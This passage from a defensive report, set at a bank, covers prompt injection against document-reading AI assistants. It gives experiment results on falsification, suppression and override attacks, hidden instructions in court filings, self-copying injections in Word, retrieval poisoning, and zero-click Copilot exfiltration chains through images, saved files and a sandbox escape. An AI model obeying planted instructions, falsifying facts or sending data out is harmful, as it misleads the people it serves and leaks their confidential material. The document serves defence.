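| Disclose | 2% | 40% |
| Suppress | 5% | about 63% (worked out from the average) |
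| Falsify | 45% | 100% |
| All five | 10.7% | 55.8% |

Falsification succeeded most often in every task, from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance. Suppression varied most, from 27% in maintenance to 78% in quality control. The quality control result is worrying for Ostrey because an inspection report that leaves out defects is much like an audit summary that leaves out failed controls.

### Why falsification works best

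Watson and colleagues' explanation is that falsification looks like normal use. Unlike an override, which is a command to abandon the model's instructions, a falsification is a request to correct supposedly wrong information, the kind of request users make all the time.

Planted corrections are harder to spot in compliance files because legitimate files also contain many corrections. Suppliers send amended questionnaires, auditors issue errata, and contract amendments replace earlier clauses. If page 31 of a file gives one date and page 58 gives a later one as a correction, even a careful human reader might well accept the later date, although nothing in the file shows which date is true.

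Better training may not solve this on its own. Training models not to take orders from documents seems to have worked against overrides, which failed every time on Claude. But a false date is information rather than an order, and the model has been asked to extract information from the document. Falsification accounted for about 85% of the attacks that succeeded on Claude. A bank that buys a more resistant model should see far fewer successful attacks, but most of those that remain may be plausible false facts.

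Claude sometimes caught a falsification. In one procurement task, planted text was meant to change a quoted price of $11,040 to one cent. Claude kept the real price and noted a suspected prompt injection. An expiry date three years too late is more plausible than a one-cent price, so it may be harder to catch.

Warnings can also leak confidential information. In another trial, Claude spotted a planted confidential section and recommended a check for data leakage, but repeated the confidential reference number in its warning. Software that forwards the model's notes to a supplier would have sent the number too.

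### How far to trust the percentages

Readers can infer little about the model a bank would use from the overall figure of 65.1%. Three of the five models are small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The small models average 86.3% and the commercial ones 33.3%, so the overall figure depends heavily on which models were tested. The files were also synthetic plain text, whereas a real supplier pack is longer and may include other pages that contradict a planted claim.

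If software scores answers by searching for the false price, it will also count answers that mention the price only to warn that the model ignored it, so some of Claude's 45% may be correct refusals. Ordinary omissions may also account for part of the suppression rate, because small models can leave out a field without any attack. The researchers ran 150 trials with no planted text but did not assess whether those answers were correct.

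Two inconsistencies are harder to explain. As described, the design has six tasks, five documents per task, five models, two placements, five aims and three variants of each attack:

6 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 4,500

The paper reports 3,000 trials, which is the total for two variants, not three. Its description of three variants may be wrong, but the paper doesn't confirm this. It also calls the most resistant model Claude 4.6 Sonnet in the methods and Claude Sonnet 5 in the results. These are different models, so it's unclear which one produced the 45%.

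I trust the ranking more than the levels. Falsification came first in all six tasks, in both placements and on both commercial models, and only a large scoring error could reverse that. Ostrey needs its own tests to find out how often its model fails.

### Hidden instructions in court filings

Courts, like compliance departments, have to read documents written by people with a stake in the outcome. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself in Connecticut filed a motion on 24 July 2026 for a default judgment that the court had already refused him. The file contained instructions in white text on a white background for any AI model that read it to agree with the motion and help undo the refusal.

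Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) describes how Judge Walter Spader found the text. He was reviewing the case on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space in a couple of the filings and looked closer. He issued a warning on 31 July and set a hearing. The plaintiff continued to hide text, now jokes, and told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI. On 6 August the judge withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically.

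The planted text misled nobody at the court. Judge Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*). The defendant's lawyers could have given the motion to a model, but Harris Beach Murtha reports no sign that any of the lawyers' tools went wrong.

Reporters for 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* later uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When they asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it answered that it had noticed one and ignored it. This was a single trial, but it suggests that an analyst should ask explicitly whether a file contains instructions to a model, because the model's output may not mention them otherwise.

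The Brazilian decision that Judge Spader cited came from a labour court in Parauapebas in May 2026. A worker's lawyers had hidden white text in his claim, telling AI models to contest the claim superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Those instructions make sense mainly for a model helping the employer write a defence. Sagin reports in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the judge fined the lawyers 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250. The employer never filed a defence, so the hidden text could not have weakened one.

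Accounts differ on who found the hidden text. *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, reproduces a statement from the court that developed Galileu, an AI tool for Brazil's labour courts. According to the court, Galileu detected the text, kept it out of processing and alerted the user, and the judge then examined it himself. Sagin credits the judge, who changed the font colour to reveal the words. The two accounts are compatible if Galileu flagged the text and the judge confirmed it.

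Neither case is evidence that planted text has changed a ruling. The two cases are also a skewed sample. Both texts openly gave the model orders, and the courts found them because someone had hidden them. Judge Spader noticed white space, which a false sentence in ordinary black type would not have left. The attacks that reach the public record may therefore be mostly overrides, which had the lowest success rate in the Purdue experiment.

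### How planted text copies itself between Word documents

A planted instruction can outlive the file that brought it in. In En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), the blogger Håkon Måløy disclosed an attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's AI writing assistant. At Ostrey it would work like this:

1. Tavelin hides instructions in its questionnaire.
2. An analyst attaches the questionnaire as source material and asks Copilot to draft a risk memo.
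3. Copilot treats the hidden instructions as part of her request and changes something in the memo, such as a figure.
4. Copilot also copies the hidden instructions into the memo.
5. Months later, a colleague uses the memo as source material for the annual review. The instructions take effect again, alter the review and copy themselves into it.

By the fifth step, nobody needs to have Tavelin's questionnaire open. The memo has an Ostrey employee as its author and is stored in an Ostrey folder, so a system that trusts internal files will trust it. Sorting passages by author doesn't help either if nobody knows the passage is there.

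Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. Its first fix, on 3 April, was a new editing mode for Copilot. Måløy's original wording no longer worked in that mode, but on 9 April he succeeded with a different task, manipulating financial figures. The second fix, on 14 July, moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day the attack, including the copying, worked again on the even newer GPT-5.6.

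The first fix stopped one version of the attack, but some form of it still worked after the second. Måløy therefore withheld the attack's wording when he published on 28 July, after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft. He gives no success rate and describes a demonstration, not an outbreak in a real organisation. Microsoft may have changed the product since.

He advises users to treat outside documents as untrusted, review attachments before using them, and review what Copilot writes before sharing it. Readers can't see hidden text on the page, so Ostrey should run its intake comparison on documents an assistant has written or edited before anyone reuses them. For important memos, staff can copy only the visible text into a clean file.

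### Poisoned retrieval stores

Planted text can also spread through the retrieval store. Suppose Tavelin's questionnaire contains a claim, presented as general guidance, that payroll companies with a certain certificate need no further audit. If the system stores that claim with everything else, it may retrieve the claim when an analyst asks about another payroll company. The planted text only has to be close in meaning to a question someone is likely to ask.

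Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, addresses this in *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026). It recommends controls on where stored material comes from, whether it is current and whether anyone has altered it. It also recommends tests with malicious content placed in the store. It gives no measurements. Ostrey could sensibly keep its own policies in a separate store that suppliers' files can't enter, and search a supplier's files only when the question is about that supplier.

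### What a check on the answer can establish

Software can search an answer for things that should never be in it, such as passwords or case numbers, but this search won't catch a wrong date. CNJ recommends such filters but warns that they work much better against leaks than against manipulation, because a summary can look impartial and still result from a hidden instruction.

Another common recommendation is to limit what the model decides. The intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts, in CIJMG's *O Fenômeno do Prompt Oculto como Nova Modalidade de Litigância de Má-Fé* (2026), advises judges to use AI for summaries, extraction and structured research, but never to weigh evidence. This is sound advice against a planted instruction to rule for one side, but it does much less to stop planted text from changing the facts the model reports. The tasks in the Purdue experiment mostly involved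 extracting and reformatting information, and on every task most attempts at falsification succeeded.

CIJMG also suggests having a second model audit the first. If two models each independently accepted a false fact 45% of the time, both would accept it about 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45). But models that read the same planted sentence are not independent, and in Li's test with Office files the same text misled all three models. A second reading is therefore more useful if it uses different evidence.

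### Checking a false certification date

Suppose Tavelin's questionnaire includes a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificate, on page 31, expired on 14 March 2026. A planted sentence on page 58 gives the expiry date as 14 March 2029, after a supposed renewal. In December 2026 the analyst asks whether Tavelin is certified, and the model answers that it is, until 2029.

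**Page-level quotations.** Ostrey can require the model to give a page number and an exact quotation for each fact. Ordinary code then searches for the quotation in text that OCR has read from an image of the page. The answer fails this check if Tavelin hid the sentence, because the code won't find it. A visible sentence passes, because the check establishes only that the words are on the page, but the page number and quotation still let the analyst see that the date came from a sentence on page 58 and not from the certificate.

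**Key fields can be extracted separately.** In a new session, the model gets only an image of page 31 and a question asking when the certificate expires. The sentence on page 58 can't influence the answer because it isn't in the context. Code compares the two dates, 2026 and 2029, and sends the conflict to the analyst. The model that read the whole file shouldn't choose the page, because planted text could steer it to the wrong one.

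**Independent records.** Watson and colleagues recommend checking facts against more than one source. The best source for the certificate is the body that issued it. Ostrey should find that body's contact details independently, because a supplier who would invent a renewal could also supply a false phone number. The bank can also check owners against a company register and get an audit report directly from the auditor. Many facts, such as how many security incidents Tavelin had last year, have no independent record.

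**Human review of favourable and missing answers.** Tavelin gains if the model reports something good or leaves out something bad, so reviewers should concentrate on those two kinds of answer. A missing answer has no quotation to check. CNJ recommends a fixed set of fields for each kind of task and a check for missing evidence. Ostrey could include a mandatory field for the certificate's expiry date. If the field is empty or marked "not found", a person checks the file.

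The four checks catch different things:

| Check | False date in hidden text | False date in visible text | Expiry date left out | Forged certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation matched to the drawn page | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the field is mandatory | Misses it |
| Certificate page read separately | Catches it | Catches it, if the planted text is on another page | Catches it | Misses it |
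| Issuer's own record | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Human review | Catches it, if the reviewer opens the certificate | Catches it, if the reviewer opens the certificate | Catches it, if the empty field triggers a review | Probably misses it |

These entries follow from how the checks work. Neither the Purdue experiment nor the Brazilian guidance measured how many false findings such checks catch in practice, or how many legitimate files they delay.

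Checking the issuer's record catches all four problems but takes the most staff time, so Ostrey should reserve it for facts that could change the rating. If the bank calculates its ratings by written rules, software can find those facts. It replaces each favourable answer with an unfavourable one, recalculates the rating and lists the answers that change it. For example, if an expired certificate would move Tavelin from low to medium risk, someone calls the issuer. Quotation matching takes little enough time to run on every answer.

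CNJ warns that human review can become a formality when volumes are high, and considers it effective only if reviewers can see the sources, the suspicious passages and the points of uncertainty. For Tavelin's certificate, the reviewer's screen should show page 31 beside the sentence from page 58, with the conflicting dates marked. If it shows only "certified until 2029" and an approve button, she may approve the finding without checking it.

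Once the issuer confirms that the certificate expired, Ostrey should correct the supplier register and record who confirmed the date and when. The bank should also search for memos and reviews that repeat the 2029 date. Otherwise, next year's model may find the false date in one of the bank's own documents, where it will look better supported than it did in Tavelin's.

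## How planted text sends confidential data out, and how to close the routes

Ostrey can correct a false expiry date once someone notices it, but it can't take back a confidential report that has reached a supplier or a thief. However, a leak caused by planted text requires several steps to happen in order, so the bank can stop it by preventing any one of them.

### Four steps to a leak

1. Planted text arrives. A supplier uploads a file, or a stranger emails a member of staff.
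2. An ordinary request retrieves it. The analyst asks about Tavelin, and the system puts the planted passage in the model's context.
3. The model gathers secret material. Following the planted text, it picks out confidential data already in its context, or searches for more with the analyst's permissions.
4. A route carries the material out of the bank.

Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. A supplier review needs the first two. Later designs try to keep them apart inside the system, but the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove.

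Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the second step can work even for an attacker who, unlike Tavelin, can't predict what the analyst will ask. The attacker sends a long email that repeats the instructions under many headings, each on a topic that employees often ask about, so that many different questions retrieve at least one passage of it.

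### Five routes out

Automatically loaded images require the least action from the victim. An image in a chat answer is written as an address, and the browser fetches the picture from that address as soon as it displays the answer. Planted text can make the model write an address that points to the attacker's server and contains confidential data, such as Tavelin's draft rating. The server records the request, including the data, even if it has no picture to return.

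Links work the same way, except that somebody has to click them. The model can give the link a helpful label, so the analyst may have no reason to hesitate.

Saved files can leak data after the model has finished writing them. A Word or PDF report written by the model can contain an address that software contacts when it opens, previews or processes the file.

Some assistants also write and run short programs, for example to add up a spreadsheet. If such a program can reach the internet, it can send out whatever data the assistant has given it.

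Outgoing messages can leak data without any technical flaw. The email tool that Ostrey's agent uses to request missing certificates can also send Tavelin a paragraph from the internal risk memo.

### EchoLeak: one email and no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, calendars and chats. Researchers have broken into it repeatedly, which makes it the best-documented case of these routes in a product that companies use. Most of these researchers work for firms that sell security products, and Ravia's account recommends his company's guardrails, so their claims about how severe or novel a flaw is warrant some caution. There is better evidence that the flaws in the table below existed, because Microsoft patched them.

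Ravia's team, then part of the company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June. The attacker sent an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything, which is why researchers call the attack zero-click, but he did have to ask Copilot a question that retrieved it. Four safeguards then failed:

- Microsoft's injection classifier let the email through. Its instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
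- Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- The browser would load images only from a list of approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request, so the browser contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft contacted the attacker.
- Copilot normally cites its sources. The email asked not to be mentioned, and Copilot left it out.

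The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation and any files or messages that Copilot had retrieved. Ravia knew of no customer setting that could have prevented it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and confirmed that it had affected no customers.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study from George Washington University, calls the attack the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that the product was real, not that a criminal used the attack.

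### SearchLeak and CoSnitch: attacks that start with a link

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed an attack that needed one click. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), a link to Copilot's enterprise search page could contain a search query, and Copilot followed instructions in that query as if the user had typed them, so the attacker didn't need to plant a document. When the victim clicked the link, which led to a genuine Microsoft site, Copilot searched their mailbox and put what it found in an image address.

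Microsoft's safeguard against this ran too late. Copilot wrapped its finished answer so that the browser would treat any image in it as plain text, but the browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it and had already requested the image. The list of approved domains also failed, because it included Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from any address it receives.

The attack could reach email, meetings, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's document storage services. Microsoft patched the vulnerability. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, mentions no reports of active exploitation.

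Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which The Next Web attributes to the required click. That requirement shouldn't reassure a bank much, because staff who checked the link, as they are taught to, would see that it led to Microsoft.

TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026 that Varonis had found another attack chain, CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with poisoned memory. An assistant's memory is a set of notes it keeps between conversations, so an instruction planted there can take effect long after the conversation that introduced it. Microsoft patched CoSnitch on its servers.

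In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a researcher describes a separate attack chain, which Microsoft has also patched, that likewise used memory to persist. It sent data out through Copilot's preview of web-page code. If Ostrey finds planted text in a supplier's file, it should therefore delete the file and check the memory of any assistant that read it.

### ReLeak: three more routes without a click

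On 3 December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich (2026) presents them in *ReLeak* as a sequel, one year on. Each began with an email that Copilot retrieved when the user asked an ordinary question, and each could reach whatever the user was allowed to see. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's defences against injection stopped none of them. Each attack used a different route to send the data out.

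The first used an image and Bing, much as SearchLeak had. The second made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with an address containing confidential data. Microsoft's servers contacted that address when they processed the file in the background. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that in the researchers' tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

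The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server.

| Attack | Click needed? | Data within reach | Safeguard that failed | Patched | Known real use |
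|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | No | Anything in Copilot's context | Injection classifier, link removal, approved domains | By June 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | One | Email, calendar, SharePoint, OneDrive | Cleaning of answers, approved domains | By June 2026 | None reported to ThaiCERT's knowledge |
| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) | Starts from a malicious link | Sensitive data available to Copilot | Copilot's guardrails, partly through its memory | By August 2026 | Unknown |
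| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | No | Whatever the user could see | Injection defences, control of image addresses | 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, saved files (CVE-2026-124132) | No | Whatever the user could see | Injection defences, background processing | 11 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | No | Whatever the user could see | Injection defences, network isolation | 17 September 2026 | None known to Cato |

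The codes are entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Cato reported its three findings between 29 July and 20 August, so the image and file routes stayed open for roughly three months after Microsoft learned of at least the first flaw. Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install but also couldn't have fixed the flaws sooner.

### Why patching one route at a time falls short

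Three of the six attacks worked because the browser was allowed to contact a Microsoft service that would in turn contact any server. EchoLeak sent data through a Teams service, and SearchLeak and the first ReLeak chain sent it through Bing. Varonis published the Bing route in June 2026, and Microsoft patched a similar one in November. Either the June patch broke another link in the chain and left Bing usable, or the Cato team found a variant that the patch didn't cover. A chat window that never loaded outside images would have stopped all three attacks, even before anyone discovered them.

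The other two ReLeak chains became possible when Copilot gained the ability to create files and run code. This is the more serious problem for relying on patches, because vendors keep adding abilities and each one may create another way for data to leak.

Some invented numbers show why the number of routes matters. Suppose each route has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that nobody has patched, and that the flaws are independent. The chance that at least one of five routes is open is:

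1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

With only two routes, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. To match that with all five routes open, the vendor would have to cut the chance of a flaw in each from 20% to about 8.5%. Real flaws aren't independent, since the same company builds all the routes, but switching off an unused route is still likely to be easier than removing every flaw from it.

A more capable model may not prevent theft either. In a demonstration, the security company PromptArmor stole files through Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent, while the product was set to choose automatically between two Claude models. When the researchers selected the more advanced one, Opus 4.7, the same injection still worked and took more documents, because the model searched more thoroughly. The demonstration doesn't provide a success rate, but it shows that greater ability can help the attacker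 once a model is following the attacker's instructions.

The patches still help, because an attacker who wants to use EchoLeak today has to find new flaws to replace the ones Microsoft fixed. There is also no public count of the attacks that the defences stopped. But finding flaws may be getting easier. Antipov reports that AI agents, directed by the researchers, helped to discover ReLeak by writing test attacks, studying Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempt.

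Copilot is a popular target that many researchers examine, so the flaws found in it don't show that it is unusually weak. When EchoLeak appeared, Willison had already seen the same pattern in a dozen other products.

### Extracting a secret one answer at a time

The attacks described so far extract a whole document or message at once. An attacker can also ask many harmless-looking questions and assemble the secret from the answers. A ten-digit account number has 10¹⁰ possible values, and log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33.2, so 34 truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to determine it. A filter that searches each answer for account numbers would miss this, because each answer is only a yes or a no.

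In *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025), Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai simulated an attack of this kind on a model connected to a company's private files. The attacker combined mild questions with indirect prompt injection, and the study used probability and information theory to analyse how much leaked. In their simulations, the attacks reliably extracted confidential material despite standard safeguards. The simulations and mathematical models support the mechanism, but they don't show how often the attack would work on the assistant Ostrey has bought.

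For an outsider, the difficulty is asking the questions at all. Tavelin can't type into the bank's chat window. Two demonstrations on Microsoft products suggest that planted material can overcome this:

- Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, describes an attack that began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker then had a live connection to the user's session. He could send a prompt, read the answer and decide what to ask next.
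- PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* reports a similar connection through a malicious Skill, an add-on that gives the agent extra instructions. The agent fetched commands from the attacker's server and could send back email, files and chat history.

Both tests used deployed products and show that an outsider can hold the kind of conversation the simulations assume. However, both come from security vendors, and neither measured how many questions it takes to reconstruct a protected record.

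In Ostrey's worst case, a single "yes" is a serious leak, because the people named in a suspicious-activity report must not learn that it exists. Planted text could hide that answer in a routine request by telling the agent to ask Tavelin for one certificate if the bank has reported an owner to the authorities, and for a different one if it hasn't. The choice of certificate would reveal the answer, yet the email wouldn't mention the report, and a careful colleague would probably approve it. Limits on the number of questions can slow the theft of an account number, but they can't stop a leak that takes only one answer. The reliable protection is to keep the report out of any session that also reads Tavelin's files and writes to Tavelin.

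### Whether criminals already do this

None of the six Copilot attacks in the table has a publicly confirmed victim. Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak carries some weight because Microsoft runs the servers and could look for traces, although it also has a commercial interest in reassuring customers. Cato's statement that it knows of no victims is much weaker evidence, since Cato can't see inside other companies' Copilot accounts. Varonis' account of SearchLeak doesn't address whether there were victims.

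A victim might also find little evidence of the attack. EchoLeak could work without the victim opening the email, and Copilot did not list the email among its sources. With saved files, Microsoft's servers sent the data after the conversation had ended. This traffic never crossed the customer's own network, so a bank monitoring its firewall would not have seen it.

There is good evidence that people plant text for models to read, both in the résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined and in the court filings in Connecticut and Brazil. But those writers wanted a favourable decision or a weaker opponent. None was trying to steal data, so these cases don't show that people plant text to exfiltrate it.

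Criminals may have had easier options. The zero-click attacks required detailed knowledge of Microsoft's systems and several flaws at once, while an ordinary phishing email can capture a password. This explanation weakens as AI agents make flaws easier to find. Ostrey can act without settling the question, because a supplier review doesn't need most of the routes.

### Closing the routes

If Ostrey builds its own review system, it can control every route directly.

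| Route | Safest setting for supplier reviews | If the bank needs the feature | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Load no outside images in answers | Store approved pictures on the bank's own server | Answers have fewer illustrations |
| Links | Show no clickable addresses written by the model | Let ordinary code build links from document numbers | Analysts must look up outside pages themselves |
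| Saved files | Export plain text into the bank's own template | Remove outside addresses before saving, and stop previews from fetching them | Some formatting and live charts disappear |
| Code | Switch it off | Run it on a machine without any network connection | Programs can't fetch current data |
| Messages | Let the model draft and a person send | Fix the recipient and wording, with only a few fields to fill | Routine requests take longer |

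These settings work only if the software cleans an answer before the browser displays any part of it. SearchLeak succeeded because Copilot cleaned the answer afterwards. The software can either check each piece as it arrives or hold the answer back until it is complete.

A list of allowed destinations can still let data out if a service on it fetches addresses supplied by a user. Varonis recommends reviewing every approved domain for such services. Allowing a whole domain such as Bing's is too broad, because it may include dozens of services. Ostrey should list the exact services it needs and block them from passing requests on. The same applies to the servers that preview and index files, which can contact outside addresses without using an employee's browser.

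The ReLeak case shows that a vendor's documented promise to isolate code isn't enough. The network block should sit outside the environment that runs the code, so that a program that escapes one restriction still meets another.

Human approval of messages works only if the approver sees the full text, the recipient and any attachments. Even then, the approver won't catch a secret encoded in an innocent-looking choice, such as which certificate to request. Fixed wording helps more if ordinary code, not the model, determines which documents are missing.

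Ostrey has much less control over a product such as Copilot. It can't change how Microsoft displays answers or processes files in the background, and its firewall can't block requests that Microsoft's servers make. It can usually control which data and tools it connects. The reviewing assistant doesn't need the analyst's mailbox, calendar or chats, so the bank should remove those connectors. The assistant then can't retrieve an attacker's email from the mailbox or leak the other messages in it. Access labels still matter, because the assistant inherits any excessive permissions its user has.

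Microsoft also offers a setting that blocks downloads of files with a chosen confidentiality label, which PromptArmor discusses as a defence against theft through Copilot Cowork. Users can then open those files only in a browser, not in desktop programs such as Word and Excel, and can't print or sync them. Few departments would accept these limits for every contract, but they may suit the suspicious-activity reports, since few people should be opening those.

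Ordinary software updates are also necessary. In March 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw in Excel that let code hidden in a workbook run without a click. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026) that Copilot increased the risk. The flaw was in how Excel handled code, so training a model to ignore planted instructions wouldn't have fixed it.

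For Tavelin's review, Ostrey could use an assistant that reads only the files in Tavelin's folder, has no internet access and returns plain text. The analyst would copy the assistant's request for the missing certificate into an email herself. This would add perhaps a minute per message and close all the automatic routes an attacker could use to get data out.

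## Leaks through search indexes, stored conversations and training

Closing those routes makes it much harder for an attacker to send the suspicious-activity report out of the bank. The report can still reach the wrong person without an attack, because the system copies it as it works. The search index holds passages from the report and their embeddings, the chat history holds answers that quote it, and the logs may hold both. If Ostrey trains a model on old cases, the model may also learn some of the wording. The access rights on the original file don't automatically apply to any of these copies.

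### Search ranks by relevance, not by permission

A search index returns the passages closest in meaning to the question. The similarity score carries no information about who may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition as a formula. A system should return document d to user u for question q only if:

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here θ is a minimum relevance score and P is the access policy. Ordinary retrieval software checks only relevance unless a developer adds the access check.

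Arceo and Narsing tested permission checks on a store of 300 synthetic documents, 100 each for finance, engineering and legal departments. They asked 300 questions in which a user from one department sought another's documents. Without the checks, 98% to 100% of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage, and with them, none did. None of the 90 prompts containing injection attempts got past the checks either, because ordinary code applied them before any text reached the model. The checks added about 19 milliseconds per search.

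The 98% figure comes from questions that targeted forbidden documents with no filter in place, so a high rate was almost certain. It doesn't measure how often real companies lack a filter. The zero figure depends on every document being labeled with the right owner and on the login system identifying the user correctly.

Filters that infer permission from the wording of a question or document are less reliable. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems. It describes one AI-driven filter that was right 85% of the time and did worse than a simple fixed one. Another caught only 74% of what it should have when users left out the project's name.

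The timing of the permission check also matters. Some systems search everything, take the top results and then discard those the user isn't allowed to see. Liu and colleagues' survey cites a study in which this approach exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, but Arceo and Narsing's filter, which also ran after the search, let nothing through. The two studies probably count exposure at different points. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) warns that a filter applied after the search acts once the data have already reached the application, where they could end up in a log even if the model never receives them.

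Late filtering also makes answers worse. In Arceo and Narsing's test, searches with late filtering found 100% of the right passages in a store of 100, 10% in a store of 1,000 and 0.2% in a store of 50,000, because forbidden passages filled the list of results before the software discarded them. An analyst who gets an empty result might conclude that the bank holds nothing on Tavelin.

### One client's files in another client's answer

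A company that reviews suppliers for several banks may keep all their files in one index. A single missing filter could then expose Ostrey's risk memo in an answer to a competitor.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs in the application code that applies such filters. Data leaked in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%), and in none when the database itself enforced the rule, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. A better reason to use database rules is that they cover every query, whereas a developer has to remember to add an application filter to each new search feature.

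A separate index for each client removes the dependence on filters. The extra storage needed depends on how much material the groups share. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains that a single index stores each embedding once, but most of the search work goes to items the user can't see. Separate indexes avoid that, but an item shared by m groups takes up m times the space. Two banks share few files, so separating them takes little extra storage. Ostrey's own departments share many, so filters make more sense there, with a separate index for suspicious-activity reports.

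### Permissions that have gone out of date

A system that copies permissions into its index has to keep the copies current. Microsoft's guide describes a pipeline that does this for SharePoint, but a person who loses access to a file may still see its content through the AI system until the pipeline next runs.

According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search, a preview version from May 2026 picks up changes to a file's own permissions the next time it runs. When the change is to a folder, library or site from which the file inherits its permissions, an administrator has to request a refresh. If Ostrey bars a team from the folder that holds Tavelin's files, the team will no longer be able to open them in SharePoint, but the index may still return passages from them.

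If the system looks up group membership with every query, removing one employee from a group takes effect sooner than removing the group from a folder. Ostrey should test both kinds of removal.

Current permissions can still be too broad. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in retrieval systems, notes that many organisations let staff in every department open all stored documents, and that people put personal data into files without realising that software will later index them. A badly protected file may go unnoticed for years until an assistant retrieves it in response to an ordinary question.

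### What failed in Copilot in early 2026

In February 2026 the press correctly reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot had been summarising emails labelled confidential, but the fault did not leak them to strangers.

Organisations can set a policy that stops Copilot from using any email or file with a chosen label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that a code error made Copilot ignore this policy for messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft published an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

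The error broke the rule that keeps labelled material away from the AI, but access control still worked. Microsoft told the news site ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This statement comes from the company at fault, but it fits the technical description, since users had written the affected messages themselves.

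That would still matter to Ostrey. If a manager had emailed details of the suspicious-activity report to a colleague, Copilot could have included them in a draft about Tavelin. The manager might then share the draft, which might not carry the label.

After the fix, the writer at Office365ITPros tested the policy with a labelled email about an invented Project Bunny. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. That reply is acceptable for most secrets, but for a suspicious-activity report it would leak the report's existence if it went to someone without clearance. The search should respond exactly as if such files did not exist.

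### Recovering text from embeddings

Some organisations keep embeddings in place of text on the assumption that nobody can reverse them. In 2023 Morris and colleagues showed otherwise with an attack called vec2text:

1. The attacker obtains an embedding, for example from a stolen backup, and access to the embedding model that produced it. Anyone can buy access to the commercial ones.
2. A model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings guesses the original text.
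3. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess and compares it with the stolen one.
4. A second model uses the difference to improve the guess. The attacker repeats this until the guess stops getting closer.

Their best version recovered 92% of short texts exactly. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried the method on newer commercial embedding models, using 800 texts per category, each 60 to 80 characters long. They ignored differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

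| Embedding model | Health questions recovered exactly | General instructions recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

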